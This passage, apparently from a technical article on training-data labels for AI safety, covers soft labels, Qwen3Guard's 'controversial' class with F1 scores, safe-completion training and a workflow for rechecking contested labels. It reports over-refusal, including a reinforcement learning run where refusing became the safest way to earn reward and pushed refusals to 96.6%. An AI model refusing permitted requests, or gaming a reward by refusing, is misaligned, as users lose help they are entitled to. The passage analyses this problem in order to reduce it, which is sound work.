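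Soft labels require several votes per prompt, and three votes give only a rough estimate. Soft labels also suit classifiers and reward models better than chat models. If 70% of annotators favored refusing a prompt and 30% favored answering it, a chat model that learned this split exactly would refuse about seven of every ten users who sent that prompt and answer the other three, which neither group of annotators wants.

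A dataset can use a third label for examples that are not clearly safe or unsafe. Qwen3Guard labels content "controversial" if its harmfulness depends on the context or the application. To find such content, the researchers trained two classifiers on half of the data, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe ones, so that one was stricter. They then ran both on the other half and labeled an example "controversial" if the classifiers gave it different labels. Developers can treat this class as unsafe in a strict mode or as safe in a loose one.

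The table gives F1 scores for the 4-billion-parameter version on four sets of prompts.

| Test set | Two classes | Three classes, strict | Three classes, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 87.7 | 88.5 | 84.5 |

No single mode was best on every test set, because the sets follow different policies. The same verdict could be wrong on Aegis and right on OpenAI Moderation. Picking the better mode after seeing the scores inflates the three-class version's results, but a developer with a written policy could choose in advance.

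This third class records disagreement between classifiers, not between people. The picric acid question could be labeled "controversial" because it is unusual, and an example that both classifiers had learned to mislabel would keep its wrong label. The class also helps only if training treats it differently. In the reinforcement learning run that drove refusals to 96.6%, the reward counted "controversial" responses as failures, so refusing was still the safest way to earn reward.

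Chat models can also learn to give partial answers, as OpenAI's safe-completion training allows. For the household chemicals, the target might name the products to keep apart and explain the danger without giving quantities or a procedure. People who disagree about whether the label should be "refuse" or "answer" may both accept that response. Yuan and colleagues report that this training made models more helpful than refusal training did, and also safer, especially on requests with both harmless and harmful uses. Graders judge the response instead of the prompt, so a grader that is consistently too strict could still teach the model to say too little. Some disputes will also remain, because some people will object to any answer.

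### An order of work

These methods fit together best if the checks on labels come before any emphasis on hard examples:

1. Write down the policy, including when a partial answer is acceptable. Then collect a small set of labels from several careful reviewers, with plenty of harmless prompts that look harmful, and keep it out of training.
2. Recheck the examples with the highest loss and those on which outside language models confidently reject the label.
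3. Recheck a few examples of every kind of request, whatever their loss. Ten random checks of the "dangerous gas" prompts would turn up about nine errors, even if the model had already learned the mistake.
4. Correct the clear errors. Give contested prompts soft labels, a class of their own or a partial answer, and leave them out of any hardness weighting.
5. Train a baseline without hardness weighting, with benign prompts mixed in that resemble the harmful ones.
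6. Add weight only to hard examples whose labels a reviewer or a model trained on trusted data supports. Keep the easy examples in training, and compare the result with the baseline.

Several signs suggest that wrong or contested labels are having too much influence on training. The most direct is a rise in refusals on the trusted harmless prompts without a matching fall in successful attacks. Another is a loss that keeps falling on the hardest training examples while it rises on the trusted set, which suggests memorization. It also helps to inspect the most heavily weighted examples regularly. If one topic, annotator or label dominates them, or if reviewers reject a growing share of their labels, the weighting is probably amplifying errors. A model that answers a contested question in one wording and refuses it in another may have memorized individual labels.
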